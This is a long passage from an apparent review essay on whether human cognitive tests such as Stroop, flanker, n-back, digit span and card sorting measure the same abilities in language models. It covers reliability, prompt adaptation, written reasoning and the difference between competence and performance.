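Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018), in *Should we stop thinking about inhibition?*, concluded that the existence of inhibition as an ability was in doubt. They gave younger and older adults a set of inhibition tasks and found only weak correlations between the scores, although they judged the individual tasks reliable. A statistical model that separated stopping a dominant response from ignoring distraction fitted the scores but explained little of their variation. Akira Miyake and Naomi Friedman had earlier made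 inhibition one of three executive functions, but in 2012 they dropped it as a separate factor and accounted for it with a general factor behind all executive tasks.

The main objection to Rey-Mermet's conclusion is that noise hides real correlations. An observed correlation shrinks with the reliability of both tests:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

In Hedge's first study, reliability was 0.60 for the Stroop test and 0.40 for the flanker test. Two tests with these reliabilities would correlate at only 0.49 even if they measured exactly the same ability. Hedge and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.14 across their two studies, which rose to 0.25 after they corrected for unreliability. Noise had therefore lowered the observed correlation, but the corrected figure is still far below the 1.0 expected if both tests measured a single ability.

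Rouder and colleagues doubt that such corrections can be trusted. They analysed 24 data sets from Stroop, flanker and similar tasks to separate trial noise from true differences between people. In a typical task, one person's reaction times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 200 milliseconds, while the standard deviation of true effects between people is about 25 milliseconds. Averaging over 100 trials per condition leaves an error of 28 milliseconds in each person's effect, which is larger than the true spread. The observed correlation between two such tasks is then about 44 per cent of the true one. Reducing the error to 10 milliseconds would take 800 trials per condition, and people get tired or practised long before that.

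The spread in true effects is small because presumably nobody is truly faster on conflicting items, so everyone's true effect is above zero. If the average is 60 milliseconds and the effects follow a roughly normal curve, their standard deviation can't be much above 25 milliseconds.

Rouder and colleagues hoped that a hierarchical model, which estimates trial noise and individual differences together, would recover the true correlations. In simulations with 200 people and a true correlation of 0.2, its estimates ranged from −0.29 to 0.58. When they applied it to data from the 2018 study, the correlation between a colour Stroop task and an arrow flanker task could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.27 to 0.39. They conclude that such data can't settle whether inhibition is one ability.

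Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025), in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty*, tried to settle the question with a better model of each decision. In a diffusion model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. The rate of build-up reflects how well a person processes the item, and the height of the threshold reflects caution. The researchers reanalysed six data sets and measured control by how much conflict slowed the build-up. In the first set, from 120 young adults who had done eight tasks, no correlation between any two of these measures clearly differed from zero. Measures of caution did correlate across tasks, mostly at 0.20 to 0.43.

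This is good evidence against a strong common ability, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. The estimate for the colour Stroop and arrow flanker tasks was −0.14, with a plausible range from −0.42 to 0.17, and the model reproduced individual differences in error rates poorly. Redesigned tasks may give a firmer answer. Kucina, Wells and colleagues obtained reliable individual scores with fewer than 100 trials per task, partly by encouraging people to process the conflicting information (*Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, 2023).

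The joint review by Rey-Mermet and Haaf has authors from several sides of this dispute, including Hedge. It reports that studies tend to find a common ability when they score the hard condition alone, but not when they remove what the hard and easy conditions share. In one 2024 study, people's speed on simple choices completely explained the supposed control factor. On this evidence, a good Stroop score doesn't justify calling a person, let alone a language model, good at inhibition in general.

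### Control, repetition or learning

Some researchers look for evidence of control in how the effect changes from one trial to the next, which doesn't require ranking people. In 1992 Gabriele Gratton, Michael Coles and Emanuel Donchin reported that the flanker effect was smaller just after a conflicting item. In 2001 Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed an influential explanation in which the brain detects the conflict and focuses attention more tightly for the next item, a process called conflict adaptation.

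Repetition can produce the same pattern. In a Stroop task with only two colours, when two conflicting items come in a row, either everything repeats ("red" in blue, then "red" in blue again) or everything changes ("red" in blue, then "blue" in red). When a conflicting item follows a matching one, exactly one feature repeats, either the word or the ink. People respond more slowly to these partial repetitions, perhaps because the repeated feature brings back the previous response. They are therefore quicker on a conflicting item when it follows another conflicting item than when it follows a matching one, even if their attention hasn't changed. In 2003 Ulrich Mayr, Edward Awh and Paul Laurey found that the effect disappeared from a flanker task when they excluded repetitions.

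Using more colours reduces this problem but can introduce another. Four words and four ink colours make 4 matching pairs and 12 conflicting ones. For half the trials to match, each matching pair must appear three times as often as each conflicting pair. The word "red" then appears in red ink half the time, so participants can learn to predict the answer from the word. James Schmidt and Jan De Houwer reported in 2011 that the sequence effect disappeared when they controlled for both repetition and this kind of learning.

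In 2014, however, Schmidt and Daniel Weissman found clear sequence effects in tasks that ruled out both explanations. Many researchers now accept that some of the effect remains with proper controls, although Schmidt has suggested that this may be because people learn the rhythm of their own responses. A sequence effect from a task without those controls is weak evidence of cognitive control. This matters when a language model receives all the trials in one conversation, because it can copy earlier items and answers or pick up on how often each appears.

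### What counts as an individual

Estimating a test's reliability or its correlation with other tests requires a set of individuals who differ. In a study of language models, an individual could be a model, a family of related models, a prompt wording or a single sampled run.

Suppose a researcher gives one model the same test 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, in separate conversations, and records the scores. All the scores come from the same model with the same probabilities, so they differ only because the software picks tokens at random, even though the data look like scores from 1,000 people. V(people) in the ICC formula is therefore zero, and so is the reliability. If the researcher also runs a second test 1,000 times and pairs the runs, the expected correlation is zero even if both tests measure the same ability perfectly, because the two runs in each pair are independent. At a temperature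 of 0, the runs would be nearly identical and add almost no information.

Extra samples do make the estimate for that one model more precise. If it answers 80 per cent of items correctly, 1,000 independent answers give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. For a claim about language models in general, the error has two parts:

SE² = V(models)/m + V(samples)/(m × n)

Here m is the number of models and n is the number of samples from each. V(models) is the variance of the models' true scores, and V(samples) is the variance of single answers. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, testing one model leaves an error of about 10 points however large n is. With 17 models and 1,000 answers from each, the error falls to 2.4 points. Gong and colleagues' 3,600 replies tell us about GPT-3.5 under one prompt, but they count as only one case in a study of language models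 as a group.

Even 17 models may not amount to 17 independent cases. Models from the same family often share training data and methods, so their scores are likely to be similar. Different wordings of a prompt are more like different versions of a test than different people. Researchers have also asked one model to play many characters, but the differences between characters then come largely from the descriptions the researchers wrote. What should count as an individual depends on the claim. Many runs of one model can support a claim about that model, but a claim that two tests measure the same ability across models needs many models.

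Language models make one part of the reliability problem easier. They don't tire, so a researcher can run 800 trials per condition, and using separate conversations keeps them from improving with practice. But more trials can't create differences between models. If every model scores close to 100 per cent, the test will rank them poorly no matter how often the researcher repeats it.

### Consistent answers are not enough

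Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each of 17 models as an individual and tested both reliability and validity. They used questionnaires about sexism, racism and moral values, in which the participant mostly rates statements. These questionnaires measure attitudes, whereas Stroop and n-back measure performance, but the question of how reliability relates to validity applies to both.

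Jung and colleagues ran each model five times and checked how many answers stayed the same when they changed the prompt. For most models, rewording the statements changed no more answers than it did for 144 American participants. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt usually had little effect. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, then kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. They rated the overall reliability as moderate.

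A model can answer a questionnaire consistently without responding to its content. On the racism questionnaire, Gemma 3 1B gave the same answers when the punctuation changed, but every answer changed when the options were reversed. A model that chose by position and ignored the statements would produce the same results.

The questionnaires also correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. However, with 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant on the usual two-sided test, even if all the models are independent. These models may not be, since sixteen came from four developers and the other, Centaur, is built on one of Meta's Llama models.

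Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with what the models did in more realistic tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Models with higher sexism and racism scores tended to produce less biased letters and recommendations, the opposite of what would be expected if the questionnaires were valid. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but steer Black users towards worse neighbourhoods. On an index of neighbourhood conditions, the gap between recommendations for white and Black users was 0.86 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 3.21 for the largest. For moral values, the correlations between questionnaire scores and the models' advice were negative or weakly positive.

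The letter-writing measure has its own flaw, which weakens the evidence on sexism. It counts "communal" words, which are supposed to reflect a female stereotype, and its list includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Praising "her work" therefore adds a communal word to a letter while praising "his work" doesn't, so some of the measured bias comes from grammar. The housing result doesn't have this problem, and it shows more clearly that fairly consistent answers can fail to predict behaviour.

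Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive topics may trigger safeguards that a request to write a letter does not. A card-sorting or n-back task is less likely to trigger them, so the negative correlations may not carry over to performance tests. Researchers who use those tests still have to make the same comparison, for example between a model's n-back score and how well it keeps track of changing information during a long piece of work.

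## What changes when a test is rewritten as a prompt

The questionnaires that Jung and colleagues gave to language models needed little conversion, because people also take them as written statements. Performance tests need much more, because the flanker task, for example, depends on split-second responses and card sorting depends on pictures. Different ways of converting card sorting have led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether models are flexible.

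### What the usual changes remove

The most important change is that earlier items stay in the input, as the letters did in Gong and colleagues' n-back task. This removes the need for maintenance, the psychological term for holding information in mind. The test still requires manipulation, such as comparing or reordering the information.

Time limits also disappear. People answer flanker items in 300 to 500 milliseconds and get about 95 per cent of the conflicting ones right, so the informative score is the extra time those items take. A model has no comparable reaction time. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* therefore scored accuracy and the probability the model gave to the correct answer. People with unlimited time would make hardly any errors on this task, so a model's accuracy and a person's speed are different measures, even though they share a name.

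When a card-sorting test is rewritten as text, the model receives a card as "two red triangles". That description gives only the number, colour and shape of the symbols, which are the features the sorting rules use. A person looking at the card has to work out that these features matter. The model therefore has to do less of the concept formation that the test was meant to measure.

The reply changes from a key press or a placed card to text, which can contain more than a choice. In the basic card-sorting prompt in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, the model has to give the rule along with the option, as in "color – 1", so the conversation keeps a record of the rule the model was using. The sample replies in the prompt also name all three possible rules, which are deliberately left out of the instructions for people.

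Finally, most adaptations drop practice. In laboratories, people often try a few items first, so an experimenter can correct misunderstandings. A prompt can only include worked examples, and these may be wrong. In the templates that illustrate how *Strong Memory, Weak Control* varied its wording, the example of sorting by number matches two yellow triangles with four green triangles and marks the answer as correct, although the cards match by shape. Any run that used one of these templates gave the model false information about the task.

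### Digit span with the digits in view

Digit span is the clearest case of a test that loses its purpose when the items stay visible. The March 2026 version of *Strong Memory, Weak Control* tested six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and all six repeated lists of 50 digits with at least 99 per cent accuracy. It found no upper limit and concluded that models generally have a larger working memory than people.

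But copying visible digits doesn't require such a memory. Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to draw on any earlier token when they compute the next one. To copy a list, a model can locate its most recent digits in the original list and output the digit that follows them. This is like a person reading 50 digits off a sheet of paper, which wouldn't measure memory span. Even if the researchers had found a limit, it would probably have reflected the size of the context window or copying errors in long lists.

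Backward digit span is more informative than forward span, because a model can't pass it by copying the list. With 15 digits, Llama 3.1 70B reversed 83 per cent of the lists correctly, and Qwen2 7B reversed none. Forgetting can't explain the drop from forward span, because the digits stay visible in both versions. The score measures how well a model can manipulate a list in its prompt by reversing it, not how many digits it can hold in memory.

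Operation span has a similar problem because its sums are partly meant to stop people from silently repeating the items, and a model doesn't need to repeat items that stay in the text. The six models scored 92 to 99 per cent, compared with roughly 53 per cent for people. Their scores were close to human ones only on n-back, and some of their errors on it may come from misunderstanding the task.

### Opposite verdicts on card sorting

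*Strong Memory, Weak Control* reports card-sorting scores low enough to be consistent with clinical impairment in a person. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) tested three commercial models from 2024 and reached the conclusion in their title, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, from March 2026, introduces NeuroCognition, a set of three tests. Models matched people most often on the card-sorting test.

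| | *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026 version) | Hao and colleagues | *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, plus small reasoning models | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Prompt | Three versions, from human-style instructions to an explicit strategy | Names the three possible rules and excludes combinations | Names the test and the possible rules, and explains how to react to feedback |
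| Rule changes after | 10 to 15 cards, whatever the answers | 10 correct answers in a row | 5 correct answers in a row |
| Written reasoning | Not allowed in the main test | Compared with and without | Allowed |
| Main score | Percentage of cards sorted correctly | Rules completed in 64 cards | How quickly the model finds each rule (maximum 1) |
| People | About 77%, estimated from a 1997 study | 4.73 rules (30 people) | 0.815 on the easy text version (11 people) |
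| Models | 12 to 52% | Text cards: 0.3 to 0.5 rules without reasoning, 4.6 to 5.0 with it | 0.230 to 0.848 on the easy text version |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the scores are put on the same scale. Hao and colleagues report the average number of errors in 64 cards, from which we can calculate accuracy. With text cards and no written reasoning, their three models sorted 37 to 39 per cent of the cards correctly, well within the range of the open models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*. With reasoning, they sorted 84 to 87 per cent correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the 30 people tested. Eight of the ten models in NeuroCognition scored 79 to 84 per cent on the easy text version, also with reasoning. The studies therefore agree fairly well about models that have to answer immediately, and their opposite conclusions come largely from whether they allowed reasoning.

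Under the human-style prompt, five of the six text models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* scored between 30 and 32 per cent, which is close to what a model would get without learning anything from the feedback. If no card is ambiguous and each rule applies for a third of the test, a model that always sorts by colour will be right a third of the time, and so will one that picks one of the three rules at random for every card.

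Reasoning isn't a complete explanation, because weaker models fail even when they reason. Two small reasoning models in the same study scored between 14 and 53 per cent, depending on the prompt. Their reasoning often reached the 30,000-token limit before they gave an answer. It also included invented cards and remarks that contradicted the instructions. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger open model, was also allowed to reason but scored only 0.230 on the easy text version of card sorting in NeuroCognition.

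The wording of the prompt also matters. Hao and colleagues removed one sentence, which told the models that the rule would never be a combination of features. Gemini 1.5 Pro then completed 2.6 rules instead of 4.8, GPT-4o 3.5 instead of 4.6, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.7 instead of 5.0. A study using only the shorter prompt would have ranked Gemini far below people. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, a prompt with an explicit strategy raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 31 to 50 per cent. But that prompt also asked for only the option number, instead of the rule and the number, so the strategy may not be the only cause.

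### Failing to find a rule or failing to drop it

Averages can also obscure the difference between failing to find a rule and failing to switch when it changes. In the version used by Hao and colleagues, the rule changes only after ten correct answers in a row. Without reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that point in five of its ten runs with text cards. In the other five, it failed to work out within 64 cards which of three rules applied, so the rule never changed and those runs don't measure flexibility.

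In the runs in which the rule did change, Claude made an average of about 32 perseverative errors per run, with only about 48 cards left after the change. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also kept using the old rule for more than half of the remaining cards. This is much closer to what clinicians mean by perseveration, but the average of 0.5 completed rules also includes runs in which there was no old rule to drop.

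The two versions of *Strong Memory, Weak Control* give conflicting accounts of the models' errors. The 2025 preprint reported accuracy of 27 to 44 per cent and perseverative errors of 31 to 50 per cent, which suggests that models got stuck on old rules. The 2026 version, which covers a different set of models and more tasks, reports perseverative errors of only 0 to 10 per cent and concludes that the models never properly learned a rule. But a model that picked one of the four options at random would match the previous rule about a quarter of the time. The lower figures therefore probably reflect a narrower definition of the error, so the change between versions is weak evidence that the models failed in a different way.

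### The three tests in NeuroCognition

NeuroCognition includes Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which the participant completes a three-by-three grid of patterns. The researchers used 140 picture puzzles and wrote 200 text puzzles, in which strings of characters replace the figures and a rule might involve the number of vowels. They argue that the ability to reason about new problems is by definition independent of the medium, so both versions measure it.

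The scores give reason to doubt that the picture and string versions measure the same ability. People averaged 81 per cent on the pictures in an earlier study, but nine people averaged 43 per cent on the strings when choosing from eight options. GPT-5 did better on the strings, scoring 54 per cent compared with about 28 per cent on the pictures. The puzzles also differ, so the change of medium may not be the only cause, but the two versions clearly make different demands. Researchers can't settle the question by definition. They would need to give both versions to the same people and check whether the scores rank them in a similar way.

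The spatial working memory test is a search for tokens hidden in boxes. The participant opens one box at a time, and once a token turns up, another appears in a box that has not yet held one. The easy version has 8 boxes and one type of token, and the hard version has 12 boxes and two types. The score is

S = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

An error is a guess the participant could have avoided, such as reopening a box that was empty or naming a box that doesn't exist. A participant who finds all the tokens but makes 2 errors in 20 guesses scores 0.90.

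For card sorting, the score depends on how quickly the participant finds each rule:

S = (1/N) × Σ (5/gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the number of cards used on rule i, including the five correct answers in a row that complete it. Unfinished rules count as zero. N is 6 in the easy version, which uses colour, shape and number twice each. It is 8 in the hard version, which adds the card's background colour.

Participants who don't anticipate a change of rule make at least one error each time, so every rule after the first takes them at least six cards. This limits their score on the easy version to (1 + 5 × 5/6) / 6, or about 0.86. Eight of the ten models scored between 0.76 and 0.85 on easy text cards. One extra card on one rule lowers the total by about 0.02, so a few lucky guesses could account for much of the difference between these models. Card sorting may look like the models' strongest test partly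 because the better models and the people all score near the maximum.

### Pictures against text

The benchmark includes text and picture versions of each test, and 11 people aged 18 to 29 did both versions of the box search and card sorting. The table gives their average scores and those of three models on the easy versions. "Record" means people could see all their earlier moves and the feedback, as models always could.

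| Easy version | People, no record | People, with record | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box search, text | 0.929 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Box search, picture | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.630 | 0.014 |
| Card sorting, text | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.848 | 0.764 | 0.841 |
| Card sorting, picture | 0.786 | 0.855 | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.107 |

The medium made little difference to people, but Grok 4.1 Fast went from a perfect score in the text box search to almost zero with pictures. In an average picture run, 51 of its 64 guesses named a place where there was no box, so the drop hardly shows a collapse of working memory. The researchers class these errors as failures of basic skills, separate from failures to keep track of the search, and find them mostly in the weaker models. The form of the answer also changes with the medium, from a box number in the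 text version to grid coordinates in the picture version, but people had to give coordinates too and did well.

Results from Hao and colleagues suggest that small errors in reading the cards can lead to low card-sorting scores. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 5.0 rules from text and 4.8 from pictures, while GPT-4o completed 4.6 from text and 2.5 from pictures. In a separate check, Claude described every card correctly. GPT-4o got every colour and shape right but miscounted the symbols on about 3 per cent of the cards. Each trial shows five cards, so about one trial in six would contain a miscounted card if these errors were independent. A single wrong answer breaks the run of ten correct answers needed to complete a rule, and a miscount can also make correct feedback seem to contradict the right rule. A model could therefore fail to complete several rules even if it had no difficulty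 switching between them.

### Does a visible record leave the ability intact?

NeuroCognition accepts that the box search no longer tests maintenance when the model is given a record of earlier moves. It argues that the task still tests manipulation, because the model has to work out from the record which boxes could hold a token. It considers card sorting unaffected, since the current rule never appears in the record and the model has to infer it from feedback.

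The human results support the first half of the argument about the box search. Across all versions, the record raised people's average from 0.900 to 0.981, and people who did the test without it blamed their errors on forgetting which boxes they had opened. But if people make almost no errors when they can see the record, the remaining manipulation is too easy to reveal much about how they differ. The adapted test may still distinguish between models, but human research on the original test can't establish what the adapted version measures.

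The claim about card sorting is harder to defend. With the record, people's average score rose from 0.782 to 0.838, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.011). The researchers call it modest and point out that the gain in the box search was about 1.5 times as large. However, people who don't anticipate the changes can score at most about 0.86 in card sorting, while the maximum in the box search is 1. Relative to these limits, the record removed about three-quarters of the shortfall in card sorting and about four-fifths in the box search. Memory for earlier feedback therefore seems to limit people on both tests, perhaps because they forget which rules they have already excluded.

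Practice could also explain some of the gain if people tended to do the version with the record second. The record may also have shown people that the rule changes after every five correct answers in a row. In the easy picture version, individual scores varied so much around the average of 0.855 that some people must have scored above 0.86, which requires anticipating a rule change or guessing one by luck. If the record helps people predict these changes, it alters the test in a way unrelated to maintenance.

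There is no comparable check for models, because they always had the record. In the closest experiment, the researchers added automatic notes that restated recent moves. The notes made no significant difference in the box search but helped somewhat in card sorting, where the gain was close to significant for hard picture cards (p = 0.052). The researchers attribute the gain to the notes keeping track of the current guess about the rule. But the notes also stated in words which feature the model had matched, which would help a model that reads pictures poorly even if it had no trouble changing rules.

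Models could also make manipulation easier by writing out their reasoning. The instructions prohibited people from taking notes during the box search and card sorting, while the prompt allowed models about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per turn. In one example, a model listed the boxes it knew to be empty, then the remaining ones, and chose from those. A person has to do the same elimination mentally, even with the record on the screen.

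A high card-sorting score in this benchmark shows that a model can infer a changing rule from a written record of feedback. Whether the model is flexible in general is less clear. Across the ten models, scores on the hard text version of card sorting correlated at only 0.24 with scores on a benchmark of how well models cope with a change of task. With so few models, that correlation isn't significant, so it neither supports nor rules out a shared ability. The average of all three tests correlated much more strongly, at 0.86, with the average of 11 general benchmarks.

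### Allowing or forbidding written reasoning

The main argument for forbidding written reasoning is that people take many of these tests under time pressure and without notes. A flanker item is meant to measure the response that irrelevant letters trigger before the person can suppress it. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, Llama 3.1 8B got 94 per cent of matching items and 47 per cent of conflicting ones right without reasoning. A version of it with further training in reasoning got 98 and 91 per cent. The gap shrank from 47 points to 7, but the second model wrote hundreds of tokens for a choice that people make in half a second. Its reasoning was equally long for both kinds of item, so using token counts in place of reaction times would not have shown a flanker effect.

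The argument is weaker for card sorting. The standard test has no time limit, so a person can think "not colour, so shape or number" before placing the next card. A model that may only output an option number can't write down such a step or refer back to earlier ones, so the restriction rules out something people can do silently. When Hao and colleagues allowed reasoning, the input for Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew to about 19,000 tokens by the end of the text version, compared with 7,000 without reasoning. Most of the difference was presumably the model's own earlier reasoning, which could serve as notes on the current rule. People have no such notes in the standard test, so allowing reasoning doesn't reproduce the human conditions either.

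The argument for allowing reasoning is that many current models reason before they answer, and people use them that way. A test that switches reasoning off may measure a system that hardly anyone uses. But reasoning doesn't always raise the score. Four models in NeuroCognition that could run without reasoning did better on the multiple-choice text puzzles with it turned off, possibly because long reasoning made them more likely to be misled by the wrong options.

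The right setting depends on the claim. Researchers have to forbid written reasoning if they want to measure how well a model handles conflict or a change of rule without intermediate text, and the result applies only to that condition. To find out whether an assistant will adapt when a user changes the rules, they should test it as people use it. Where possible, they should run both conditions on the same items, as Hao and colleagues did. With only one condition, their three models could have appeared either impaired or normal, depending on a single instruction in the prompt.

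## When a model fails without lacking the ability

A model can also score low on a test such as n-back because it is doing a different task from the one the researchers intended.

### A memory limit or the wrong task

GPT-3.5's d′ was above 1 in every block of 1-back, lower on 2-back, and barely above 1 on 3-back. Gong and colleagues used 1 as their threshold, so they put the model's limit at three. GPT-4 stayed clearly above 1 at all three levels, and they didn't test it on higher values of n because of the cost.

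A memory limit does not explain the results of one of Gong and colleagues' own variants well. They mixed each letter with three to six random symbols and told GPT-3.5 to ignore the symbols. Its d′ was then no longer clearly above 1 even on 1-back, so by the same threshold its capacity had fallen to one letter or less. They compare this to distraction in people, but the model may have had trouble picking out the letter, which would lower its score at every n without any change in memory.

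A participant who follows the wrong rule can also look overloaded. Suppose the task is 2-back and the letters are B, G, B, B, G, B. The first two letters have no letter two places before them, so scoring starts at the third.

| | 3rd letter: B | 4th letter: B | 5th letter: G | 6th letter: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter two places back | B | G | B | B |
| Correct 2-back answer | match | no | no | match |
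| Letter one place back | G | B | B | G |
| Perfect 1-back answer | no | match | no | no |

Someone who performs 1-back perfectly gets one answer in four right. That score suggests a memory that can't hold two letters, but this participant made no mistakes under the rule they were following. In Gong's blocks of 24 letters, neighbouring letters seldom match by chance, so a perfect 1-back performer would answer "no match" nearly every time and have a d′ close to 0.

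In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5 and seven open models. They used Gong's letter sequences but asked the models to name the earlier letter in each reply, as in "a and k are different", to show which comparison the model was making. They could score the same replies against other values of n, for example by checking whether replies to a 2-back test would have been correct for 1-back. The prompt included a full example sequence with the right answers before each main test.

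The models fell into three tiers. The table shows how often each one named the correct earlier letter.

| Tier | Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Low | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Low | Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Low | Qwen 1.5 32B | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Middle | Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Middle | GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
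| High | Qwen 2 72B | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| High | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Since every model was perfect on 1-back, requiring a minimum score on the easiest version would not have screened out any of them.

Hu and Lewis then examined one model from each tier more closely. They gave each model 2-back instructions and measured the probability it assigned to three sets of answers, correct for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. Qwen 1.5 14B gave the 1-back answers the highest probability, with or without the example sequence, and its actual replies were also consistent with 1-back almost throughout. Gemma 2 27B favoured the 1-back answers with the instructions alone and the 2-back answers when the example was added. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the 2-back answers with the instructions alone.

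Gemma 2 27B still scored only 0.57 on 2-back because it drifted to 1-back. It started with the right task, but about halfway through the sequence its replies fitted 1-back better. Hu and Lewis suspected that early errors were causing later ones, since a model's replies stay in its input. They replaced Gemma's first replies with 1-back answers. The more of these the prompt contained, the more Gemma continued with 1-back. Correct replies had a much weaker influence. GPT-3.5 was in the same tier, and Hu and Lewis attribute its low average to the same kind of drift.

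Qwen 1.5 14B also had a practice session like those in human studies. It received four-letter sequences, with corrections, and had ten attempts to get two in a row right. It never did so for 2-back or 3-back. In one reply it copied a phrase from an earlier correction, stating that the letter two steps ago was "v" when it was "n". Limited memory capacity is unlikely to explain errors on sequences this short.

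Alternatively, Qwen may have understood the instruction but had no reliable way to find the letter two places back. It would then use the previous letter instead, and would also assign higher probability to 1-back answers. When Hu and Lewis asked models in another experiment to write out the most recent letters before comparing, even the low tier improved greatly, so those models could retrieve the letters once the format spelled out the steps. But this format lets a model copy most of the list from its previous reply, so the result doesn't fully settle whether the original problem was comprehension or retrieval. Either way, the low score is not evidence of a limit on how many letters the model can hold.

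### What happened at 10-back

Llama 3.1 70B did well enough on 3-back that Hu and Lewis tested it up to 10-back. They ran these tests with and without graded practice, in which the prompt first shows solved sequences for 1-back, 2-back and so on, up to the level being tested.

| Llama 3.1 70B | 8-back | 9-back | 10-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match or non-match, no graded practice | 83.33% | 78.25% | 71.92% |
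| Correct match or non-match, graded practice | 90.08% | 90.08% | 84.75% |
| Correct earlier letter, no graded practice | 75.25% | 66.08% | 57.1% |
| Correct earlier letter, graded practice | 79.83% | 80.17% | 71.67% |

The 71.92 per cent is only about 5 points above the 67 per cent that a model would score by always answering "different". The letter-naming figures are also inflated, because they appear to include the first ten letters of each sequence, for which the right reply is "none". Even if the model got all of those right, it named the correct letter in about 26 per cent of the remaining cases without graded practice and 51 per cent with it. Both figures are far above the 5 per cent expected from guessing among 20 letters.

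Graded practice improved the scores even though it makes the prompt much longer, which should hurt a model with too little memory. Part of the decline therefore probably came from the model misunderstanding the task. Scores still fell as n rose, however, and Hu and Lewis claim only that comprehension and keeping to the task explain the differences between models "at least in part". Their results cast doubt on the limit of three but don't show that models have no limit.

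Dongyu Gong, first author on the GPT-3.5 study, has since defended a narrower version of the capacity account. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang trained transformers directly on n-back, which makes misread instructions an unlikely explanation for errors. As training went on, the models' attention concentrated on the letter n places back. At higher n, the attention weights were spread more evenly (they had higher entropy) and performance was worse. Gong and Zhang suggest that this dispersion might cause the capacity limit, but the correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

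Hu and Lewis's attention analysis gives another reason for caution. An attention head, one of many units that compute attention in parallel, distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. Hu and Lewis measured the average weight that each head placed on the correct earlier letter during 2-back. The highest average for any head was 72 per cent in Qwen 2 72B and 39 per cent in the much weaker Qwen 1.5 14B, which fits the idea that focused attention helps. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate model, no head exceeded 9 per cent. A model can evidently do the task well without any single head concentrating its attention on the correct letter.

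### Performance and competence

Psychologists who study infants and animals often have to decide whether a failure reflects a missing ability. They distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested on that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should do the same. Infants, for example, drop their toys, but they also stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they know unsupported objects fall, and that they drop toys because their motor control is poor.

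Because critics may object that "knowledge" treats a model too much like a person, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, readily suspecting that a model with a good score lacks the ability but rarely that a model with a bad score has it.

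When a model fails a test despite having the ability under study, the usual reason is an auxiliary demand, which is anything else the task requires, such as following the answer format. Removing such a demand is different from making the test easier. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, give the example of an arithmetic test, which larger numbers make harder while still testing only arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a demand on reading.

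Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank predicted that auxiliary demands would hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested open models of different sizes and at different stages of training, using a more demanding and a less demanding version of each task. One comparison was between free answers and a choice between fixed ones. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. The model had to write the answer in the more demanding version, while in the other the researchers only checked whether it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3.

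The other pair compared explicit judgements with probabilities. In the demanding version of the grammar task, the model saw two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence ending in "chairs", and had to say which was more correct. The simpler version compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Across these tasks and others, models did better when the demands were lower, and the gap narrowed as models grew larger or were trained for longer.

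Guessing could explain some of the gap in the first comparison. A model that guesses between $1.50 and $3 will be right half the time, but a model that writes a random amount will almost never be right. That alone would produce a larger gap in weak models. The grammar comparison is stronger evidence because both versions offer two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent on each.

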